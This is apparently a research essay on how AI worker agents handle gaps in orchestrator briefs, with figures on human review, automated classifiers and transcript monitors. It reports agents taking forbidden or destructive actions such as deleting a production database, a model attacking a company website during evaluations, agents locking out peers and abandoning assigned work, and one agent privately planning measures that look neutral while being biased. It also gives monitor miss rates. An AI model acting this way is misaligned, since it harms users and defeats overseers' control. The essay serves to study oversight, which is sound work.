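| Treatment | Worker recognised the constraint | Worker chose a forbidden action |
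|---|---|---|
| No repair | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore all four parts of the constraint | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Restore everything except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Leave the handoff and tell the worker to check authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Leave the handoff and tell the worker to request human approval | 85.9% | 0.0% |

Better briefs and more careful workers were almost equally good at preventing the immediate harm on these tasks. When the handoff included all four parts of the constraint, even a deferential worker behaved correctly. Making the worker more careful, through the authorisation check, prevented nearly all the forbidden actions even though 95.3% of the handoffs remained defective.

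A worker agent may correctly refuse to send a vendor summary without approval, but if its handoff still describes the approval as a formality, the next agent to read it may be less careful. A test that checks only final actions would miss the misleading handoff. In a separate comparison, lightly summarised handoffs deactivated a quarter of the constraints but caused no forbidden actions.

If an orchestrator has room for only one part of the constraint, the stop status seems to be the one to include. With newly written handoffs, workers chose forbidden actions in 81.2% of runs without a repair. Restoring only the prerequisite, which told the worker that the approval was missing, lowered this to 73.4%. Restoring only the stop status, which told the worker to stop, lowered it to 0.0%.

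However, the 85.2% doesn't measure any model's default. The worker's basic instructions were to treat the handoff as authoritative, to take a safe alternative if the handoff contained an explicit stop or a duty to check approval, and to treat caveats as no obstacle. A worker that read "approval is missing" as a caveat and carried on was following those instructions. Without them, it might have stopped far more often.

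Real worker agents may still be fairly deferential. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models implicitly trust output from earlier agents and generally aren't trained to question the authority behind an instruction. This makes the set-up plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

The careful worker in the experiment also behaved that way because of its instructions. Sun and colleagues told it to check authorisation, and in those runs they also showed it the proposed action alongside possible safe alternatives. The result shows that models can catch a weakened constraint when asked to look for one, but the experiment doesn't test whether training could make them do so by default. A developer who wants this behaviour now can put the check in the standing prompt instead of relying on the orchestrator to include it.

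Even a careful worker can catch a problem only if there is some sign of it. Many of the damaged handoffs kept a trace of the missing approval, which a worker could find by looking. Cerruti and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the record contains a false permission and gives no hint of a problem. They used only agents that had made no mistakes when their records were correct, neither carrying out an unauthorised request nor refusing a legitimate one. When given a false permission, those agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials. Correcting the record almost eliminated the unauthorised actions.

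If the handoff had included a false statement that the security team had approved the vendor summary, a worker could have checked for authorisation, found that statement and sent the document. To catch the error, the worker would have had to consult another source, such as the security team's records or a person who knew that the review hadn't happened.

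## Who checks a brief before a worker acts on it

Someone who knew that the security team hadn't approved the vendor summary could have stopped it from going out, but only if they saw the handoff in time. The third premise of the argument about defaults is that no human reviews a brief before it takes effect. People do review much of what surrounds a brief, including the standing prompt, the worker's permissions and the finished work. The brief itself is harder to review because the orchestrator writes it in the middle of a job and the worker normally starts on it immediately.

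### What people review

The standing prompt exists before the job begins, so a person has time to read it. Anthropic advises teams to keep the files that define a project's workers under version control, where colleagues can see and improve them, but nothing enforces this. In Anthropic's walkthrough, Claude writes the file, including the standing prompt, and the user opens it to confirm that the settings match the request. If someone edits the file during a session, Claude Code usually detects the change within seconds and uses the new version for the next delegation.

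Users also set permissions. Claude Code's built-in workers inherit the main conversation's permission rules, so a command the user has forbidden there is forbidden to them too.

A human often checks the finished work too, although this is becoming harder to keep up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. A check at the end also comes too late to prevent some mistakes. By the time the manager can look over the booking confirmation for her team dinner, the worker has already paid the deposit.

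Some developers no longer write even the first instruction by hand. Buntz (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying "My job is to write loops". These loops are small systems that keep an agent working until it meets a set condition. A person working this way could check the loop and the result without reading the prompts in between.

### What the user and the orchestrator can see

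When Claude delegates a task, the transcript shows a row with the worker's name and a short description, such as "code-improver(Suggest code improvements)". For the dinner, the row might read "booking-agent(Book team dinner)". The manager couldn't tell from this row whether the brief included her £40 limit.

Claude Code also has a screen for people who run many sessions in the background. Each row shows whether a session needs input, its last response and when the user last dealt with it, according to Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code*. The user can open any session to read the full transcript. Happier, another product for running coding agents, lets users open a supported worker's transcript from a list of agents or from the main conversation, according to its documentation.

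A user can often find out what a worker is doing by reading its transcript. But the transcript doesn't exist until the worker is running, so a user who finds the brief there sees it only after the worker has started acting on it.

The orchestrator wrote the brief but sees little of what follows, since it gets back only the worker's final message. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, this applies to forks too. If the booking worker reports only a confirmation number, the orchestrator won't learn about the deposit either.

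### How much reading it would take

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed oversight of agents' actions as one of three things the public should be able to track. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 45 per agent per hour if the number of agents stayed steady.

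Those figures don't reveal how many of the agents were workers or how many briefs they received, so any estimate of the reading involved needs some assumptions. The number of people who would have to be reading at any moment is:

agents × share that are workers × briefs per worker per hour × minutes per brief ÷ 60

| | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once (reported) | 30,000 | 30,000 |
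| Share that are workers (assumed) | 10% | 50% |
| Briefs per worker per hour (assumed) | 1 | 2 |
| Minutes to read a brief (assumed) | 1 | 2 |
| Briefs per hour | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| People reading at any moment | 50 | 1,000 |
| Full-time staff on 40-hour weeks, day and night | 210 | 4,200 |

A large company could afford the wages in the lower-cost case. But every worker would have to wait for someone to read its brief, and in a minute or two that reader could only notice something odd in the text. To notice that a limit is missing, the reader would also have to know what the user originally asked for.

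Checking every brief looks more manageable for one person with a few workers. Someone with three workers, each getting a new brief every 15 minutes, would have 12 briefs to read an hour. At a minute each (these numbers are also assumed), that would take 12 minutes. With 20 workers, the most Claude Code allows at once, the same pace would require 80 minutes of reading every hour.

Reading only the briefs that could lead to an irreversible action would save a lot of time. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of the tool calls sampled from the company's API appeared to be irreversible. If the same share of briefs led to an irreversible action, the higher case would need 8 readers at a time instead of 1,000. The true share is probably higher, since one brief can lead to dozens of tool calls. Somebody would also have to pick out these briefs in advance, and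 a brief like "Book a table for six near the office, Friday at 7" gives no sign that the worker might make a non-refundable payment.

### How closely people check what they approve

In the same study, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

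On the API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones appeared to have some human involvement. These figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

None of these figures measures whether people read briefs. Anthropic includes messaging other agents among the things tools can do, but doesn't report results for it separately. The API analysis also covers each tool call in isolation. A person counted as "involved" may have approved a file edit without seeing the brief that led to it.

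More recent data suggest that approval is often a formality. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But when Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command per session, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

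The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product change. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to doubt that an "approve this brief?" prompt would achieve much if it appeared dozens of times a day.

People seem to be more critical of plans. When Claude presents one for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. A brief is more like a plan than a shell command because it describes in ordinary language what someone is about to do, so people might read briefs more carefully if products presented them the same way. This is a guess, since users may reject a plan because they want a different one rather than because they noticed an omission.

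### What automated checks catch

A model can review actions instead of a person. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and it has since announced the same default for most Claude apps. In this mode, a classifier model allows or blocks each tool call. It is meant to block calls that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

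The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers and, as Willison noted, would have let through the other 11%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model did the grading and flagged sessions aren't typical, but both comparisons favour the classifier over the average human.

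A check at the moment of action can catch a problem that no reader of the brief would have foreseen. For example, a classifier that looks for irreversible actions may stop the worker when it tries to pay the restaurant's deposit. The classifier is far less likely to stop a cancellable booking for a £48 menu, even though that booking breaks the manager's limit.

Anthropic says auto mode also checks that actions match what the user intended. In one internal case, someone asked for read-only access to billing and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked it because of the mismatch. Anthropic doesn't discuss in the announcement how the classifier determines the user's intention, which matters a lot when it checks a worker. If the classifier had the manager's own message, it could catch the £48 menu, but if it had only the brief, it would be missing the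 same limit as the worker.

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a similar monitor that works with both Claude Code and Codex. Fixed rules settle 55% of actions in the company's own traffic, for instance by approving anything that only reads. A cheap model screens the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger one. This is a sensible way to save money, but the worker that researched the wrong semiconductor shortage did its damage by searching and reading. Rules like these would have approved its searches whatever their purpose.

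### Automated review of the brief itself

Claude starts a worker by making a tool call, so a classifier that checks every tool call should also check the brief. It could block a brief with an instruction to wipe a database. But it screens for danger, and a brief that omits a price limit looks harmless.

A second agent dedicated to reading briefs could do better if it also had the user's conversation. It could compare the two and send the brief back to have the £40 limit added. Models can already do something like this. In Sun and colleagues' study, AI judges recognised most of the weakened constraints in the handoffs they read. But those judges were assessing one particular constraint, which is easier than working out what an ordinary brief should include.

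The reviewing agent might even think of deposits, because it knows how restaurants work, but it would then have to decide whether to raise the point. Almost every brief leaves something open, and a reviewer that objected to every gap would stop the work. Which briefs it approved would therefore depend partly on its own default about which gaps matter. Simpler safeguards avoid some of this. For example, a program can check whether the orchestrator has filled in every required field, or a standing instruction can require the worker to check its authorisation.

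### Monitoring after the fact

On Anthropic's internal platform, a monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 in total. A second system reads transcripts afterwards. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the share flagged at one or two in every 1,000. If both figures cover the same traffic, the system reads between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and people look at roughly one in every one to two million.

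Reading transcripts afterwards can't undo what has already happened, but it can expose behaviour that develops gradually or across several agents, which a check on single actions would tend to miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a search that found four models had reached the open internet during evaluations. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company's website in four runs.

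It's also hard to know how much these systems miss. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents rarely do anything harmful or that the monitor rarely notices when they do. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* says that, as far as its researchers know, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about this kind of monitoring. It recommends that companies plant artificial attacks in transcripts and report how many reach a human reviewer. Apollo Research ran a version of this test on auto mode, whose classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

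### Where the third premise holds

In large fleets of agents, humans very likely review almost none of the briefs, because reading them would take too many people. Humans probably don't review briefs in most interactive coding sessions either, though the evidence for this is indirect and comes from what the products display and how people treat other approvals. A careful user with a few workers could review their briefs, but would usually have to interrupt a worker that had already started.

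Where people still approve individual actions, they may stop a bad one without seeing the brief. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when the work involves high-stakes changes to live systems.

Many agent systems have some check on what the worker does. A monitor checks every action on Anthropic's internal platform and every tool call in auto mode. Systems that other developers build on the API vary more. About 80% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

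These checks limit what a worker's defaults can decide, mostly by blocking actions that would look dangerous to someone who knew nothing about the job. Picking the £48 menu or the wrong chip shortage looks ordinary, so it is likely to pass every check unless the checker knows what the user wanted.

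## How a worker fills a gap: infer, ask, stop or assume

Suppose nobody reads the brief for the team dinner, and the booking worker comes to the £120 deposit, which its instructions don't mention. It has four options:

- Infer: look for the answer in material it can already open, such as the company's expenses policy or a record of past dinners.
- Ask: put the question to the orchestrator, wait for a reply and carry on.
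- Stop: end the run without booking and report the deposit.
- Assume: pick an answer and act on it, by paying or by choosing a restaurant that doesn't want a deposit.

If no instruction tells the model whether to infer, ask, stop or assume, its default determines what it does. A developer can add a rule such as "ask if anything is unclear", but the model still has to notice that there is a decision to make and judge what counts as unclear.

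### Noticing the gap

Some gaps get in the way of the work, and others don't. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested the difference on 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on a server's access log. They wrote complete instructions for each task, then removed or blurred the goal, the context (for example, which data source to use) or the constraints. They ran five recent models in four harnesses, a harness being the software that runs a model's tools and manages its context. These are the averages for complete instructions and for instructions with something missing:

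| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents without a goal mostly failed to finish. Leaving out the constraints did little to hinder agents, which finished as often as those with full instructions, but every agent without them that finished broke a rule missing from its instructions. The rule-breaking result partly reflects the scoring, because graders applied the original constraints whether or not the agent could have known about them.

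Agents also asked about missing constraints much less often than about missing goals. The published averages imply that they asked a question in at least 24% of the runs with a missing goal, but in at most about 10% of the runs with missing constraints.

The manager's £40 limit is a missing constraint. A worker can book a £48 menu without difficulty, so nothing prompts it to check for a limit. The deposit is easier to notice because the restaurant asks for it.

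Models can miss even large gaps. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model shorten 500 software bug reports by cutting details such as error messages. They then gave coding agents either the full or the shortened report and told them they could ask questions if anything was unclear. In the first three turns, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked no questions for 81% of the shortened reports, Claude Sonnet 4 for 44%, and Qwen 3 Coder for all of them.

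Stronger encouragement helped some models. When the prompt told Sonnet 3.5 to check that it had everything it needed before proceeding, it missed only 9% of the shortened reports, but it also asked unnecessary questions about 24% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt. These models are old, so the rates are out of date, but the experiment shows that whether a model asks can still depend heavily on its default, even when the prompt includes a rule about asking.

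An agent that doesn't ask may still have noticed the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, distinguishes agents that state an assumption and proceed from those that show no sign of noticing a gap. The difference matters because the orchestrator usually sees only a worker's final message. If that message includes "I assumed there was no price limit", the orchestrator can spot the mistake and have the booking changed.

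### Inferring the answer

A worker can sometimes fill a gap in its brief from the context available to it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified only when the request and the available context together don't determine what to do. The same brief can therefore be clear in one workspace and underspecified in another. If the booking worker can open an expenses policy that forbids deposits, it can infer that it shouldn't pay one.

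Agents also ask better questions when they look for the answer first. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked about what they couldn't find. When the prompt required questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, including about details it could have found in the code. It asked roughly six questions per task and Sonnet 4 roughly four, yet they obtained similar amounts of information.

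Searching costs money, though, and may find nothing. When Huang and colleagues left the context ambiguous, agents used an average of 181,000 tokens per run, compared with 107,000 when the instructions were complete. They succeeded in only 27.8% of the runs with ambiguous context. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents may have spent the extra tokens finding and comparing possible data sources.

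An agent can also mistake a plausible answer for one the evidence supports. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine software maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. When an instruction referred to "the old one" and several objects fitted, agents often picked a likely candidate from the surrounding files and acted on it without confirming. If the booking worker finds that last year's dinner involved a deposit, that is some evidence about this year's, but not enough to be sure.

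### When models ask

Ji and colleagues built 69 such jobs and wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. They tested five combinations of model and harness. The share of runs in which the agent asked a question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%.

Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but the potential damage made almost no difference to whether they acted. They went ahead in 65.5% of runs when the job affected something contained and 64.0% when it affected a shared or live system. Ji and colleagues explain that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask ("Which branch do you mean?"), while the danger of an action doesn't point to a specific missing fact.

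A worker with the same habits might ask which office the manager meant but pay a non-refundable deposit without checking. This is an extrapolation from software maintenance to restaurant bookings, but it is a reason not to assume that workers are most likely to ask about the decisions that are hardest to undo.

Ji and colleagues tested mostly small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini. The newer models in *AM-Bench* didn't ask much either. With incomplete instructions, they asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. The harness also mattered in Ji and colleagues' experiment, where Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, an independent one. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex makes asking a more obvious option, but they didn't test this.

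Asking can help a lot. Vijayvargiya and colleagues let agents question a simulated user (GPT-4o) that had the complete bug report. When agents had to ask questions, they resolved up to 74% more of the shortened reports than when they worked without asking. Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its performance on complete reports. A real user might be less cooperative and know less.

Huang and colleagues' agents got no reply to their questions, so the researchers estimated how much replies would help by counting, for each agent that asked, the result it got with complete instructions. By this estimate, replies would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0.0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing, mainly because so few agents asked in that case.

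Training can change when a model asks. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a small model with two rewards. The first depended on whether the query was ambiguous, which taught the model when to ask. The second measured how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, which taught it what to ask. Their model beat the strongest existing method on three question-answering tests, even though that method used a larger model. Those tests didn't require the model to act on anything, but the result suggests that language models' tendency to guess can be changed.

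### Giving workers a way to ask

Most of these experiments gave the agent someone to address, at least in principle, but a worker often has no return channel (a way to send a question and get an answer before its run ends). *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes multi-agent systems in which a worker could only use its tools or submit a result. A worker with a question had to submit the job unfinished, and the orchestrator then had to start another worker, which could not continue from where the first had stopped.

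Feng and colleagues write a worker's assignment as Φ = (g, C, Ω, B), where g is the subtask, C is the context the orchestrator supplies, Ω is the set of tools and B is the budget of steps. In earlier systems, all four stayed fixed until the worker finished. Their own system, POrchestra, adds three messages that a worker can send at any point:

- Submit returns a finished result.
- Revise requests a change to the subtask, context, tools or budget.
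- Stop ends a line of work.

In each message, the worker describes its progress and what is blocking it, makes a specific request and includes the supporting tool results. The worker pauses while the orchestrator decides whether to change the assignment or end the run. If the orchestrator changes the assignment, the update goes into the worker's history, and the worker continues from where it paused.

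One argument for letting workers interrupt is that help may otherwise come too late. Suppose a worker runs for at least H steps, a problem is equally likely to arise at any step, and the orchestrator's help is useful only if it comes within δ steps. If the orchestrator can respond only at the end of the run, the chance that it responds in time is at most δ/H, or 10% for a 50-step run with a five-step window.

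POrchestra did better than every alternative Feng and colleagues tested. On GAIA2, where events change the task while agents are working on it, POrchestra beat the best alternative by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the workers' model. The gain was 2 to 8 points on GAIA, a test of research questions, and only 1 point on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software bugs. The paper's headline gain of 9.1% is the average relative improvement across the three tests.

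In a separate experiment, the researchers took tools away from workers partway through their runs. Workers that could request changes recovered in 92% of cases, and help came after an average of 1.67 steps. Having the orchestrator check in at fixed intervals also worked if the checks were frequent, but it cost more and could interrupt workers that didn't need help.

These results support giving workers a return channel, but they don't isolate the effect of questions about gaps in a brief, because workers could also request changes when a tool failed or the situation changed. Feng and colleagues also prompted workers to consider contacting the orchestrator when they met an obstacle they couldn't resolve themselves, and a missing price limit isn't an obvious obstacle the way losing a tool is.

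Asking also helps only if the orchestrator knows the answer or can find out. It could tell the booking worker about the £40 limit, but it would have to ask the manager about the deposit. If it guessed instead, as GPT-5 did with the book titles, asking would not have helped the worker.

Questions from workers can also improve later briefs. Feng and colleagues had a model examine each request for changes and decide whether the orchestrator was at fault. The orchestrator was at fault if a subtask was unclear, but not if the user had changed the task. Training a small orchestrator on these judgements as well as the final results raised its success rate by 1.8 points on GAIA and 3.1 points on GAIA2, compared with training on final results alone.

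Agents don't always ask for missing information, even when they can. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents working for different people or organisations could message one another. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lead agents often contacted no one and wrote their drafts without documents that another agent held. Whether they made contact depended mostly on whether the task explicitly identified who had the documents. When they did ask, they routinely submitted their work before the replies arrived, and this became more common in larger teams.

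### Stopping

A worker without a return channel can still end its run and put the question in its final message. If the question is about the deposit, this causes a delay and the manager might lose the table, but that's usually a smaller mistake than wrongly spending £120.

Stopping is useful only if the orchestrator learns why the worker stopped. Ji and colleagues found that agents explicitly refused in no more than 2.5% of runs for any combination of model and harness. Agents more often stopped after analysing the problem, writing a plan or doing a dry run, without asking a clear question. Codex-5.1-mini did this in 25.7% of its runs in OpenCode.

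An orchestrator that receives only a plan might mistake it for a finished job or start a new worker with the same brief. A final message such as "The restaurant wants a non-refundable £120 deposit, and I need to know whether to pay it" would give the orchestrator a question to resolve.

### Assuming, and how often the guess is right

Earlier studies also found that models ask too little. The literature review in *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one in which ten models consistently did so, and another in which agents tended to make up missing details that a tool needed instead of asking for them.

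A worker's guess is often right when the gap concerns a widely shared preference. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They left some requirements out of each prompt and checked whether the model met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, it met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time.

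The rate was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that applied in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers build common formatting preferences into models during training, while special cases are harder to predict. The deposit is one of these special cases.

A model that guesses unstated requirements correctly can also stop doing so when its developer updates it. After an update, performance on unstated requirements was almost twice as likely to fall by more than 20% as performance on stated ones. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025. The stronger ones guessed somewhat better, so current models may well do better than those tested.

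A model that guesses well about the form of an answer may still guess badly about which object to act on. When Ji and colleagues' instructions named a unique target, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the references were vaguest. Across all the instructions, agents chose a wrong target or went too far in between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The researchers credited only one safe action per job, so some of these agents may have done something defensible. They based the jobs on documented incidents and the known behaviour of real tools, but made most of the instructions vague on purpose and let the agents act without confirmation, so the figures don't estimate how often such mistakes happen in ordinary work.

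The consequences can be serious. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a provider of software that car-rental businesses relied on. Reportedly, an agent working in a test environment deleted the company's production database and backups.

An assumption is much safer if the manager can reverse it. The booking worker could choose a restaurant that doesn't require a deposit, or hold a table that she can cancel for free. Choosing the reversible option by default would prevent a lot of damage, even when the worker guesses wrong about what she wants.

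### What these studies leave open about briefs

The instructions in the studies by Huang, Ji, Vijayvargiya and their colleagues represent requests from a human user. Yang and colleagues studied prompts of the kind developers write in advance. None of the four studies measured how often a worker asks about a brief from an orchestrator, so applying their rates to workers is a guess.

A worker might ask an orchestrator more or fewer questions than it would ask a person. It might ask fewer if it assumes that the orchestrator has already checked the details with the user, or more if a question to another agent seems less of an imposition than a question to a busy person. The gaps in a brief may also be harder to notice than those in a vague request from a person, because orchestrators tend to add details. A brief may read as complete even when it omits a constraint or contains a wrong guess.

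The study by Shekkizhar and colleagues comes closest to this setting because its agents received requests from other agents. When an agent was asked about documents it didn't have, it sometimes replied that they were probably on the other agent's machine. Other times, it made assumptions and fulfilled the request without mentioning that the documents were missing. The study doesn't report how common each response was. Its agents also worked for separate parties, so a worker in an ordinary orchestrated system might behave differently.

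### How several gaps add up

Even good defaults can produce a bad result when a job has many gaps. In a made-up example, a brief leaves seven gaps, the worker's default is right for each one 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all seven defaults are right is 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

| | Each default right 95% of the time | Each default right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
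| Seven gaps | 70% | 93% |
| Three gaps | 86% | 97% |

If a brief leaves seven gaps and the worker has an independent 95% chance of filling each one correctly, it has about a 70% chance of filling them all correctly. A better brief that leaves only three gaps raises that chance to 86%. Better defaults, which fill each gap correctly 99% of the time, raise it to 93% without any change to the brief. Which improvement is more worthwhile depends on how hard it is to close four gaps compared with training a model to make one-fifth as many mistakes.

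Assuming that errors are independent may understate the chance of a perfect result. A worker that misunderstands what kind of dinner the manager wants could get several decisions wrong at once. If all the errors occurred together, the chance of a perfect result would be 95% however many gaps there were. Many gaps also don't matter, so a job can go well even if the worker fills some of them wrongly.

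Defaults probably also vary in reliability, as the difference between format and special cases in Yang and colleagues' results suggests. Suppose six of the seven defaults are right 99% of the time and the other is right only 70% of the time. The chance that all seven are right is 66%. If the orchestrator gave an explicit instruction in place of the weak default, that chance would rise to 94%, while replacing any other default would barely change it. An orchestrator therefore benefits from knowing which defaults its workers tend to get wrong.

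### When the same brief needs different actions

Some gaps have no default that is right in every case. Suppose two managers' orchestrators write the same brief for a team dinner, but one manager is willing to pay a deposit and the other isn't. If the worker sees nothing else that distinguishes them, it will do the same thing for both and be wrong for one.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives the exact condition. Let x be a possible situation, Ω(x) everything the agent observes in it, and C(x) the set of actions that would be valid. The agent can be sure of choosing a valid action if and only if, for every observation y, the situations that produce y have at least one valid action in common:

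⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all x with Ω(x) = y

If k situations look identical to a worker and no action works in more than one of them, no strategy, including choosing at random, can guarantee a success rate above 1/k in every situation.

The worker observes more than the brief. If the two managers' companies have different expenses policies and the worker can read them, it can tell the two situations apart. A tool helps if some query would return different results in the two cases. Talking to other agents doesn't help if none of them has the missing information.

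The condition also supports stopping. Paying is wrong for one manager and refusing to pay may be wrong for the other, but waiting to pay and reporting back could be acceptable to both. A worker with that default would satisfy the condition without knowing which manager it was working for. The default fails when waiting is a mistake, for example if the restaurant has one table left and the manager would have paid.

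Heng tested the limit with logs of 60 changes that three teams had made to a shared setting. The model had to name the current version. With the last change hidden, the log gave no way to choose among three possible answers, so chance was one in three. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last change. When it couldn't, it solved 12, 17 and 14 of them at low, medium and high reasoning effort. It did no better with a second agent as a verifier (13 out of 40) or a majority vote over five attempts (13 out of 39). The score returned to 40 out of 40 when the model had either one sentence stating the current version or a tool that could read the hidden change.

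The model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the change was hidden, so it seems to have recognised that it was guessing. But the task required an answer, so stopping wasn't an option.

A companion study with two Claude models shows how a default can produce worse results than chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved all 80 tasks when told the current version, but no more than 6 when it wasn't told. In 76 of the 80 tasks, it named the version from before the hidden change, as if that change had had no effect. The test was designed so that this answer was always wrong.

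Heng's result concerns guarantees, and a default can still do well on average. If 95% of managers who send this brief would approve the deposit, a worker that always pays will be right 95% of the time. A more capable model with only the same brief and files can't do better than that by choosing whether to pay. For a gap like this, improving from 95% to 99%, as in the illustration, would require new information, such as a fuller brief or an answer from the manager.

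## The same instructions given to different models

If a worker's defaults settle whatever its instructions leave open, two models with different defaults should get different results from the same instructions. Researchers can test this by giving the same instructions to different models, then changing the instructions for each model. If one model pays the restaurant's £120 deposit and another, given the same brief, reports back instead, the difference comes from their defaults. If both report back once the brief includes "don't pay a deposit", that sentence was enough to override the first model's default.

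Models differ in ability as well as inclination, so different results may not reflect different dispositions. For example, a worker that can't operate the booking tool won't pay a deposit, whatever its disposition.

### Three agents with incompatible jobs

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which models behaved differently under the same instructions. Researchers started three instances of one model in Claude Code and told each to migrate the same Python backend (the part of a program that runs on a server) to a different language. None of the instances knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

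The instructions didn't cover what to do if someone else was changing the same system, and every model handled this badly at first. The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and interfered with the others' work while protecting their own.

After that, 98% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5 (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never reached a settlement. In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

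The 98% figure somewhat overstates how well Mythos 5 behaved. Models of its class often locked out the other agents before negotiating. A truce also means only that the agents agreed, and their users might not have. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers abandoned the migrations they had been told to carry out. One agent working in Rust privately considered which measures would look neutral while favouring Rust. Asking a person before holding a contest would have been a better default.

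Ability probably explains part of the difference between models. Anthropic attributes the older models' escalation to a recurring inability to consider other agents' goals. But skill at carrying out tasks didn't make a model restrained, and the more capable models could take forceful action sooner.

These agents were peers with no orchestrator above them, but two workers with conflicting briefs would face much the same problem, and neither would be likely to learn of the conflict from its brief.

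### Building a game under three prompts

Another of Anthropic's experiments varied both the model and the instructions. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build an online text-based fantasy game, using a shared forum and code repository. The baseline prompt told them to form teams and work together. A second prompt specified which teams to form, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

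According to Anthropic, the prompts made little difference, but the five models coordinated very differently. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) but merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged a large share of its changes and worked substantially on shared files.

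The evidence about the prompts is thin, so this supports the argument about defaults less strongly than it appears to. Every version of the game was bad, with confusing controls and a pace no human could follow, so a better prompt had little chance to show an effect on quality. Anthropic also averaged its figures for merging and sharing across the three prompts, so they show how the models differed but not how much each prompt changed their behaviour.

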